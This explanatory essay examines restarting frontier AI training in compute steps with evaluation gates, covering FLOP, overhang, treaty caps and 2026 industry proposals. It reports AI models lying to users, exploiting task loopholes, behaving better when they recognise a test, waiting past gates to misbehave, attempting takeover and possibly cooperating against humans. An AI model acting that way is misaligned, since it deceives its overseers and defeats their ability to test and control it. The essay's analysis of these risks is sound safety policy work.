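# Restarting frontier AI training in steps: compute increases with evaluation gates after a halt

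## What does it mean to restart frontier training in steps?

A stepwise restart is a proposed way of ending a halt on the largest AI training runs. An authority would raise the limit on the size of a run by a set multiple, rather than lift it all at once. Developers would train at the new size, and the authority would examine the resulting models before deciding whether to raise the limit again. The authority could be a national regulator, an international body or, in a weaker version, a group of companies that hold one another to a promise. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day and the runs that produce them.

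No government has yet run such a schedule, but the idea has support inside the industry. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a first limit on development, a concrete condition for going past it, and further limits after that. His one example of a condition was a successor to the current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), drawing on Reuters, noted that he did not specify the condition, how to measure it or who would verify it, and those details make up most of a schedule.

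### Training compute and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model works through data. These adjustments require arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation with decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

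Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, can carry out about 1.9x10^20 FLOP in a week. The total for a whole run is that figure multiplied by the number of chips and the number of weeks, then reduced because chips never work at top speed throughout. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025) cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. At top speed, those chips would have carried out roughly 6x10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of training runs, estimates 2.1x10^25, so on these figures the chips averaged about a third of their top speed.

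The small raised number in 10^25 is the number of zeros after the one. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^27 is two orders of magnitude above 10^25, or a hundred times as large. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold altogether. Growth of 5x is about 0.7 of an order of magnitude.

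People disagree about what counts as training compute. When Epoch AI compares models, it counts the final training run but not the experiments that led up to it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, partly because the later stages usually added only about 1% to the total. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues for strict limits on AI, uses the broadest definition, which includes data preparation and any other computation that fed into the model. The 1% figure is now out of date. Transformer reported that by October 2025 developers were putting so much into the later stages that the cost was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. A limit that covered only pre-training would now miss much of the compute, so it is more sensible to count all the FLOP used to train the model, in both early and late stages.

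### Why more compute has tended to mean more capability

During pre-training, a model guesses the next token (a word or a piece of one), and researchers track its average error, called the loss. The loss falls so regularly as compute rises that researchers describe the relationship with scaling laws. Pachocki's post reports the loss of OpenAI's models under another name, log-perplexity. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models with a loss below 0.8 had striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which value.

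But compute alone doesn't determine how capable a model is. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 but reasoned better. xAI's Grok 4 came from the largest known training run of its time, but Transformer notes that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi interprets OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Better methods also let developers get more out of each FLOP, so some people prefer to measure effective compute, which adjusts for these improvements.

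For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute first, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and then to choose safeguards based mostly on tests of those models. This approach suits a stepwise restart quite well, because compute determines where developers must stop next, and the test results at that stop determine whether they continue. Heim and Koessler also accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, as long as regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

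### One cycle of the schedule

A halt is a binding or voluntary stop on training runs above a stated size or of a stated kind. In August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily halted one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited as background a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model might reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. A halt by size sets a cap, which is the largest training run anyone may carry out at a given time.

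As a running example, suppose a halt has frozen the cap at 10^27 FLOP and the parties now want to raise it a thousandfold, in stages, to 10^30 FLOP.

The first cycle starts with the cap at 10^27. A developer trains a model at or just under the cap, which takes months. GPT-4 took about three months. Epoch AI finds that runs have been getting longer and estimates the economic limit at about nine months. Testers then check the finished model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for signs that it would evade its developers' control.

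Even after good results, the cap stays in place for a dwell time, a minimum period set by the schedule so that problems missed in testing can show up in use. The next stage is the gate, where someone must produce the kind of evidence the schedule named in advance, and someone else, with the power to refuse, must approve it. If they approve it, the cap rises by one step, which is a multiple such as 2x, 4x or 10x. With a 10x step, the new cap is 10^28. Developers may then train at that size, and the cycle begins again.

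If a model fails the test, the fallback rule determines what must happen next. The cap might stay where it is or drop, or the developer might have to fix the model and try again. The authority has to write this rule before the first test, because a fair rule is much harder to agree on once everybody knows whose model has failed and how much money is at stake.

Increasing training compute from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP takes three steps of 10x, five of 4x or ten of 2x. At the recent growth rate of 5x a year, developers without gates would make the same increase in a little over four years.

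A gated restart differs from simpler arrangements because it makes each increase in compute wait for evidence and a decision. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but does not forbid training above it; a company that crosses it must notify the European Commission, evaluate its model, reduce serious risks and keep the model secure. Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model, which forbids larger runs but includes no timetable for growth. A government could also raise the cap slightly every month, regardless of test results.

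### How large these numbers are

A standard laptop would need about 30 million years to perform 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that a training run of that size would take at least 200,000 of the specialised chips AI companies use, and probably more, for about three months.

Training GPT-4 took about 2x10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the starting cap, and training Grok 4 took roughly 5x10^26 FLOP, half the cap. The Grok 4 figure was the largest published estimate in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) when somebody would reach 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

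At the other end of the example, a run at 10^30 FLOP would use two thousand times the training compute of Grok 4 and, at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, would cost almost a trillion dollars. That cost will fall, since Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% each year. But for the first years of such a schedule, money and chip supply would rule out runs at the top of the range even without a cap.

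Where the frontier stood in late 2026 is uncertain because developers have not disclosed training compute for that year's closed models. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, reports finding no reliable compute figures for recent models. Extrapolation does not settle the question either. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, would have put the largest run past 10^27 around the start of 2026, whereas You expected no pre-training run of that size until 2027. The example's 10^27 is therefore a round number near the frontier, and the true value could well be higher.

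This secrecy makes it hard to check whether developers are keeping to a schedule. When a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. It tried the method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than a whole step of 2x. An authority with only public test scores could not tell whether a company had stayed under the cap or had already jumped to the next one. It would need records from the developer or the data centre. According to Heim and Koessler, one advantage of compute as a measure is that the firms supplying the chips can confirm how much a customer used without revealing how the customer used it.

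### A cap at the frontier or below it

In the standing example, the halt freezes the cap at roughly the size of the largest runs so far. No company has to give up a size of model it has already trained, which makes such a halt easier to agree on. The drawback is that the first step takes developers to sizes nobody has tried. Testers would have to evaluate an unfamiliar model using tests with no track record at that scale.

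A halt can also set the cap well below existing models, as proposals for a limit around 10^24 FLOP do. Returning from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would be a thousandfold increase, but developers have already trained models across most of that range. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. The first above 10^26 in its data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI's extrapolation gives about 30 models of that size by the start of 2027. Almost half of the large models on Epoch AI's list, mostly those at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, had parameters that anyone can download, so testers could study them without a developer's permission.

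Restarting at model sizes that are already familiar lets testers calibrate their tests. Suppose the cap has just risen to 10^25 and a developer presents a new model of that size. The public has used models of that size for years and knows a great deal about what they can do. If the official tests miss an ability that users found long ago in comparable models, the tests are too weak, and the testers learn this while the mistake does little harm. They can also record their predictions for the next size up and compare them with the results. By the time the cap reached 10^27, the authority would have a track record showing how reliable its tests and forecasts had been.

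The rehearsal would be imperfect because the old models are only a rough guide to new ones. A model trained in 2027 on 10^25 FLOP will do more than GPT-4, which used twice that, because training methods have improved since GPT-4. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, also acknowledges that researchers do not know well how compute spent after pre-training changes what a model can do, and that they have not fully settled how to count FLOP. Even if the tests work at familiar sizes, they may miss an ability that first appears at 10^28 FLOP.

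A low cap also has greater drawbacks. It forbids runs of a size that companies have already carried out, and governments must decide what happens to the larger models already in use. If those stay in service, new models would be smaller than those on the market until several steps had passed, and developers would have little commercial reason to train them. The authority might have to pay for the calibration runs itself.

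## Why restart in steps rather than all at once?

Wherever the cap is set, an authority can end a halt by lifting the cap entirely, letting it grow at a fixed rate, or raising it in steps with a gate before each one. Lifting it entirely is simplest because it needs no testers or timetable, and it gives people the benefits of better models soonest. The main argument against it is overhang, the capability gain that developers could realise quickly once the limit goes because chips and methods accumulated during the halt.

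### How much compute a halt stores up

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 clusters, the large groups of chips on which companies train models. They found that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5x a year between 2019 and 2025, or about 6x every two years.

Suppose a two-year halt has frozen the cap at 10^27 FLOP, and a run of that size took three months when the halt began. By the end of the halt, the leading cluster could finish the same run in about two weeks, or complete a run of 6x10^27 FLOP in three months. A developer willing to train for nine months, which Epoch AI estimates is about the longest run that makes economic sense, could reach 19x10^27 FLOP. After a five-year halt, a three-month run could use nearly 100 times the capped compute, rather than 6 times. These figures leave out any gains from better training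 methods.

The table compares the largest possible run under the three options after the two-year halt, in units of 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that clusters keep growing at 2.5x a year and that runs still take three months. The steady cap grows at the industry's recent rate of 5x a year, or about 14% a month. The stepped cap doubles once a year, provided every model passes its gate.

| How the halt ends | At the restart | One year later | Two years later |
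|---|---|---|---|
| Cap lifted entirely | 6 | 16 | 39 |
| Cap grows 5x a year | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Cap doubles at a yearly gate | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Lifting the cap all at once produces a sixfold jump in the first generation of models, which the stepped and steady caps avoid. But the stepped cap in this example rises more slowly than the clusters grow, so the amount of unused compute keeps growing. After two years of steps, developers would have enough compute to train at about ten times the cap. If a court or a new government then cancelled the schedule, the jump would be larger than if the authority had lifted the cap on the first day. The steady cap would catch up with the clusters in a little over two and a half years.

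Steps can also be too large. A 10x step on the first day would allow more compute than the clusters could deliver in three months, so for a while it would be almost the same as having no cap.

### Would developers catch up?

The 6x figure assumes that clusters keep growing during the halt. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the usual worry in similar terms, with governments banning AI progress for five years, hardware improving throughout, and the ban then ending completely. Hardware might not improve that fast. Pilz and colleagues attribute the 2.5x annual growth about equally to more chips and faster chips, each of which contributed 1.6x a year in the leading clusters. If companies stopped enlarging their clusters but still replaced old chips with new ones, computing power would grow about 2.6x over a two-year halt rather than 6x.

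The stock of AI chips would probably keep growing during a halt, but more slowly. The hardware for xAI's Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025, cost about $7 billion, and the price of a leading cluster had been nearly doubling every year. Few companies would pay for an even larger one if they could not train on it. However, companies also need chips to run existing models for their customers, and a halt on training would leave that demand in place. Even strict proposals for a halt leave the chips in existence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put large groups of chips under inspection but let their owners keep using them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement could therefore move quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take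 a decade or more.

More compute also does not immediately produce more capability. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple scenarios for what follows a halt. In one, developers return to where they would have been without it. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the halt. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two but does not know where. A run at 10^28 FLOP goes better if the developer did one at 10^27 a year earlier, and a halt removes that practice. It also weakens several things that speed up AI research, such as revenue from new models, the investment they attract and the help they give researchers. These effects make full catch-up less likely.

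AI Impacts looked for overhang in other technologies and found no clear example. The closest case in the discussion of its findings was land speed records, which had some catch-up growth that did not last. The lack of a clear example is weak evidence against overhang in AI, because few technologies depend on a single input as heavily as AI depends on compute, and outside rules have rarely frozen such an input for years.

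How a halt ends matters as much as how long it lasts. According to AI Impacts, rapid progress follows only if developers can largely catch up and either the limit disappears suddenly or they evade it. A limit might disappear because it expires on a set date, a court strikes it down, or a government becomes alarmed by a foreign rival's progress. AI Impacts therefore prefers safety audits of training runs, or perhaps a gradually rising limit, to a limit that simply ends. It also argues that time is most valuable when models are close to being very dangerous, since researchers then have better models to study and a clearer idea of the dangers. If developers made two years of progress in a single jump, researchers would lose that time.

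Even if catch-up is only partial, overhang is a good reason not to lift the cap all at once. But it is not a reason for evaluation gates, because raising the cap by 14% a month also prevents the jump, with far less administration. Gates cost money and delay useful models, so they need a separate justification.

### The case for gates

The argument for gates depends on four premises:

1. Dangerous properties appear in weaker forms before they appear in forms that people cannot survive.
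2. Tests can detect these weaker forms.
3. People have time to act on what the tests find.
4. The next model resembles the last one closely enough for the findings to carry over.

If all four hold, an authority that pauses to evaluate after each step will see warning signs while the problem is still manageable. A cap that increases on a fixed timetable would keep increasing despite those signs.

There is some evidence that dangerous properties appear first in weaker forms. Scher and colleagues point out that current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users, although developers try to prevent both. Those models could not take over the world, so researchers can study the behaviour at little risk. But nobody has shown that this holds for every dangerous property, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

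Detection depends on the quality of the tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual during it. But testers can improve their methods, and an authority that distrusts the results can refuse to raise the compute cap.

A gate also creates time to act, which is its clearest advantage over steady growth. But the model evaluated at the gate already exists. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop training before it produces a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control the system's use as well as further training. A gate that only established whether the current model was safe could therefore come one step too late, so the authority has to use evidence from this model to judge whether the next one will be safe.

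That judgement depends on how closely the models resemble each other. Similar compute doesn't guarantee this, because a developer may change its methods between runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by 7.2x, or about two years of ordinary progress. With a change like that, a cautious 2x increase in compute could be a much larger step in capability than it appeared.

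### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, deny that lessons from weaker systems will carry over when it matters most. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) of a "first critical try", meaning the first time people operate a system that could kill everyone if they got its design wrong, leaving nobody to try again.

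Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, accepts that people can learn from experiments on weaker systems but doubts that they can learn enough. Every experiment that people can safely get wrong involves a system too weak to overpower them. If such a system reasons well, it will predict that an attempt would fail, so it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and that reason disappears once a system is strong enough to succeed.

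MIRI's online supplement to the book compares this to choosing a national dictator. You could first make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abused his position. But he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good conduct would tell you little about what he would do with an army.

A stepwise restart has a serious weakness. A trustworthy model would pass each gate, but so would an untrustworthy one that was waiting for a better chance to misbehave. If the tests measured only behaviour, evaluators could not tell the two apart even after ten passes in a row.

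Yudkowsky also cites the example of the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost in 1993 after an eleven-month flight. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked, slowly built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. AI developers understand how their models work internally far less well than NASA understood space, so Yudkowsky expects a larger gap between tests and real conditions.

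Another of his examples is the fall of France in 1940. German units came through the Ardennes one after another, but too quickly for France to rebuild its defences between them. The comparison fits an AI race better than it fits a gated restart, because a gate holds back the next model. But it also applies to a gated restart if the model being tested can act against its testers.

These examples show that a first attempt can fail despite careful preparation, but not how likely failure is. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, notes that people sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith therefore separates the claim that the first critical try must succeed from the claim that people cannot learn enough beforehand.

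### What smaller steps can change

Supporters of steps can reply that a small step keeps each new model close to one that testers have already studied. If the cap doubles each time and testers have examined a model at the old cap, the first model able to overpower its overseers will have at most twice the training compute of one they have examined. With 10x steps, it could have up to ten times as much.

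In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier argues that people will have more than one chance if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. In her view, the book's conclusion requires a radical break between the first dangerous system and everything before it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* applies similar reasoning to AI systems that help build their successors. At first, such a system would need to produce only a slightly more capable model that people could still trust.

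*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review, argues that gradual progress does not remove the problem. If a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier replied there that AI systems could surpass human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to take over. Biologists had told her, for example, that the engineering in some takeover stories would require many slow laboratory experiments. She thinks people's actions during this period could decide the outcome, but she does not claim that gradual progress guarantees a good one.

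Small steps could also make it less likely that a single system gets far enough ahead to overpower everyone else on its own. Carlsmith recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. If each new model is only a little better than the models already guarding computer networks, defenders have a better chance of resisting it. But then people depend on other AI systems for protection, and Carlsmith worries that those systems might cooperate against humans.

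The case for restarting in steps depends on each model resembling the last. Smaller steps make this more plausible for a model's abilities, and testers can check their forecasts of those abilities at every gate. Motives are harder to predict, because a small increase in ability could turn a hopeless takeover attempt into a promising one, and the model's behaviour could then change sharply. Nobody can fully test for this change without giving a model a real chance to take over. MIRI allows that a good enough theory of how AI systems think might let researchers predict the change from a model's internal workings, but the first real test of that theory would come only when a model had that chance.

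How much this weakens the case for gates depends on the danger. Gates are well suited to the danger that criminals will use a model to break into computer networks, because people can survive the early failures and learn from them, and the model's hidden motives matter much less. If the worry is that a model will overpower its overseers, good results at earlier gates are much weaker evidence of safety. Lifting the cap all at once would be even worse, since developers would reach the dangerous level with less warning and less practice. Yudkowsky and Soares would keep the halt in place instead. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions only after certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence.

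## Which published plans would raise compute limits in stages?

Several published plans would let a limit rise earlier or more gradually than Yudkowsky and Soares would allow. Most specify where developers must stop but are vague about how they may continue. The treaty proposals set compute caps in FLOP without setting out a series of increases. In November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that would rise in response to evidence, but they gave no figures.

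### A Narrow Path

Miotti, Bilge and colleagues (2024) wrote the three-phase plan *A Narrow Path* for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. They assume that AI could cause human extinction and ask what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years.

In Phase 0, called Safety, countries would create institutions and pass laws strong enough to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, international institutions would keep those controls from collapsing, either through rivalry between governments or because a country or private group went ahead on its own. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would work out how to build very powerful AI that stays under human control. That work includes a "metrology of intelligence", a reliable way to measure how capable a system is.

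The summary of *A Narrow Path* defines the plan's phases by what institutions and scientists must achieve, not by a series of compute figures. Humanity can turn to Phase 2 once a stable international system exists, which is a condition on governments rather than on any model. In the running example, by contrast, the cap rises from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP because testers have examined a model trained at 10^27.

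Miotti and colleagues would first prevent superintelligence, then make the controls stable, and only then concentrate on measurement and safe design. A stepwise restart would instead develop much of the science of measurement as compute limits rise. If a single bad model could be fatal, it is safer to have the science before raising the limits, but researchers would then have to develop it without the newest and most informative models.

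*A Narrow Path* aims for its Phase 0 controls to work for 20 years, but this is not a waiting period after which a cap goes up. A cap that doubled every year would rise about a millionfold in that time, from 10^24 to 10^30 FLOP. A schedule of yearly doublings would therefore fit the plan only if its gates could stop the increases for years at a time.

The plan also provides for a joint international laboratory, and Phase 0 includes a rule against AI systems improving other AI systems. When critics called that rule too onerous, the authors replied that it applied only to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, not to software people write by hand. But developers find today's language models through such optimisation, so the rule would still affect nearly all the AI systems that people now find useful.

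### Treaties with a compute cap

Several other proposals do give figures. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global compute cap, with a "moratorium threshold" at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path* with Miotti, drafted a treaty with two thresholds, at 10^23 and 2.5x10^25 FLOP. GPT-4's training compute is just below the higher one.

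How long a restart would take depends heavily on the starting limit. If the limit doubled at each step, an authority would need fourteen steps to get from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, but only six from 2.5x10^25. At one step a year, starting from the lower of Bilge's two figures would add eight years.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI also has two thresholds. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This middle band would be useful in a restart because inspectors could gain experience with permitted runs before having to approve larger ones. If the cap then rose tenfold, the authority would have to decide whether to raise the monitoring threshold too. Leaving it at 10^22 would preserve more information but give inspectors a wider range of runs to watch.

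The MIRI draft includes a procedure for revising its thresholds, but that is not a plan for a restart, because an authority may need to lower a cap as well as raise it. The transformer estimate that Scher and colleagues cite implies that training methods ordinarily improve by about 2.7x a year. If that rate continued for five years under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers could by the end get results that would have taken about 140 times as much compute at the start. Research would probably slow down during a halt, but inspectors cannot stop people from finding better methods just by watching large data centres. To hold capability steady, the authority would have to keep reducing the cap.

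Scher and colleagues set conditions for lifting their restrictions, including the record of success in alignment research, but these concern the state of the science as a whole. They could help an authority decide when to end the halt, but would be little help in deciding whether the first new cap should be 2x10^24 or 10^27. This fits the agreement's purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely. Its drafters accept that the world would give up useful AI capabilities in the meantime and that the United States would lose its technological lead.

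Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human sets a much higher hard limit on training, at 10^27 FLOP. This would block the largest future runs, but no developer is publicly known to have completed a run above the limit. Larger runs would stay illegal until countries agreed to lift it.

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human also counts the compute behind earlier models. If one AI model produces data for another, the second model's total includes the computation behind the first. The count goes back through earlier models until a human has significantly changed the data. When it is unclear whether an earlier computation affected a later one, Aguirre would assume that it did.

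For example, suppose a developer uses Grok 4, which took about 5x10^26 FLOP to train, to write practice problems for a new model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train. Under an ordinary count, the new model complies with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, even though it may have learned a good deal from a model trained with about 500 times that much compute. Aguirre's count adds Grok 4's training compute to the new model's total, which puts it over the cap. This closes a loophole in any restart that leaves older, larger models in use. But with a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, the rule could forbid almost any new model whose developer had used a current AI system to prepare the data. The rule fits better with a cap near the frontier, like Aguirre's own.

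Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional treaty with something close to an evaluation gate. A developer seeking to exceed a compute threshold would have to accept audits of its models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Under the treaty, permission depends on evidence, and someone can refuse it. But the treaty controls individual projects above a fixed compute threshold, whereas a stepwise restart controls how the threshold itself rises. Under the treaty, a developer with good audits could in principle go from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP in one run, if the institutes allowed it. Under a stepwise cap with 10x steps, even a careful developer would have to stop at 10^27 and wait for the evaluation results. The difference matters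 most if auditors tend to overestimate how well they understand a developer's next model, because a fixed step limits the damage from that mistake.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law on frontier AI with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier itself.

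Amodei still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His proposal would therefore slow current development rather than restart it after a halt, although Anthropic did delay pretraining its next model. But two of his principles resemble parts of a stepwise schedule.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, where an AI system builds its successor, which builds another, without human involvement or understanding. He doesn't object to all use of AI in development, since companies have used it for years to write code and filter data. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to make future ones more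 capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

Suppose a company finished such a model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, its staff could not use it to make future models more capable until 30 April. They could still use older models for that work, and according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they could use the new model for safety work immediately.

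This is a kind of dwell time, but it limits how a company uses a model, not how large its next model may be. During the 60 days, the company could begin a training run ten times the size of its last one. The restriction also ends unless the agency acts, whereas a cap in a gated restart stays in place until somebody approves an increase. An agency short of staff or under political pressure would therefore let development continue under the 60-day rule but hold it up under a gated restart.

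Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the speed limit's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. In the group's simulations, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are midpoints of very wide ranges. The assumption about small improvements is also generous to the rule, since Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer might escape it by improving its models a little at a time.

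Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower development, which is longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks the slowdown would probably have to be international.

### Amodei's capability thresholds

Amodei's fifth principle looks more like a series of gates. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as calling for a block on training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the idea as a possible checkpoint system, in which a model that reached a defined capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be deployed.

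Amodei prefers this approach to caps on computing power. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency would choose the thresholds and that the essay gives no values for them. So the plan indicates roughly what kind of evidence the agency would want, but leaves open where the first checkpoint would be and how far the second would be from it. If the agency put the checkpoints far apart, a company could make very large gains between one and the next.

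Lifland disagrees with the choice of unit and would rather cap the compute that companies devote to AI research. He also doubts that the well-defined administrative process Amodei wants could prevent contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He still thinks the government should be able to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

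In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi supports mandatory risk reports and tests but asks who would decide whether they were good enough. A company could evade the requirement by writing a report that satisfied its wording but revealed very little. He also thinks companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An agency that relied on such reports and evaluators could approve a model without seeing the most important evidence.

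### OpenAI's evolving limits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They reason that even an AI system with perfectly good values could escape human control if people no longer understood what it was doing.

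NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that the limits could increase for two reasons: greater confidence in safety measures, and growth in human capabilities. The first works like an ordinary gate. The second is specific to this proposal, which sets the limit relative to people, so the permitted level of AI could rise if people became better at understanding and checking AI systems. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and one missing detail is how to measure growth in human capabilities.

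The essay also calls for successive thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman would define the thresholds using perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier, along with other evaluations. They want the conditions for crossing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can still oversee what the models do.

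Of the plans here, Altman and Brockman's comes closest to a stepwise restart in its general form, with a limit, then evidence, then a higher limit. It is also among the least complete. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they do not state where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one didn't. The plan relies on standards that AI companies would agree on among themselves, and it gives governments no specific role.

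The lack of a verifier weakens Altman and Brockman's argument for shared standards. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and they complain that a company that slows down alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Under a common standard, each company would know what the others had promised, but without inspections it would not know whether they had kept the promise. The perplexity figures would not settle this either. According to Diario TI, OpenAI calculates its own from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and Pachocki has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between companies.

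Governments would probably have to get involved anyway, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei thinks limited exemptions may be needed so that companies can cooperate on safety. He also welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common yardstick. The two proposals could fit together, with a public agency enforcing thresholds that the companies had helped to define, though the agency would still have to choose their values.

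### How much of a schedule exists on paper

The table compares each plan's compute limits and what it would take to raise them. In the treaties proposed by Miotti and Wasil and by Bilge, the "parties" are the countries that sign.

| Plan | First limit | Who may raise it, and on what evidence | Step size stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | No series of caps in the summary | The phases depend on stable institutions and scientific progress | Not in the summary |
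| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | The parties, by changing the treaty | No |
| Bilge | 10^23 and 2.5x10^25 FLOP | The parties, by changing the treaty | No |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | Countries, by international agreement | No |
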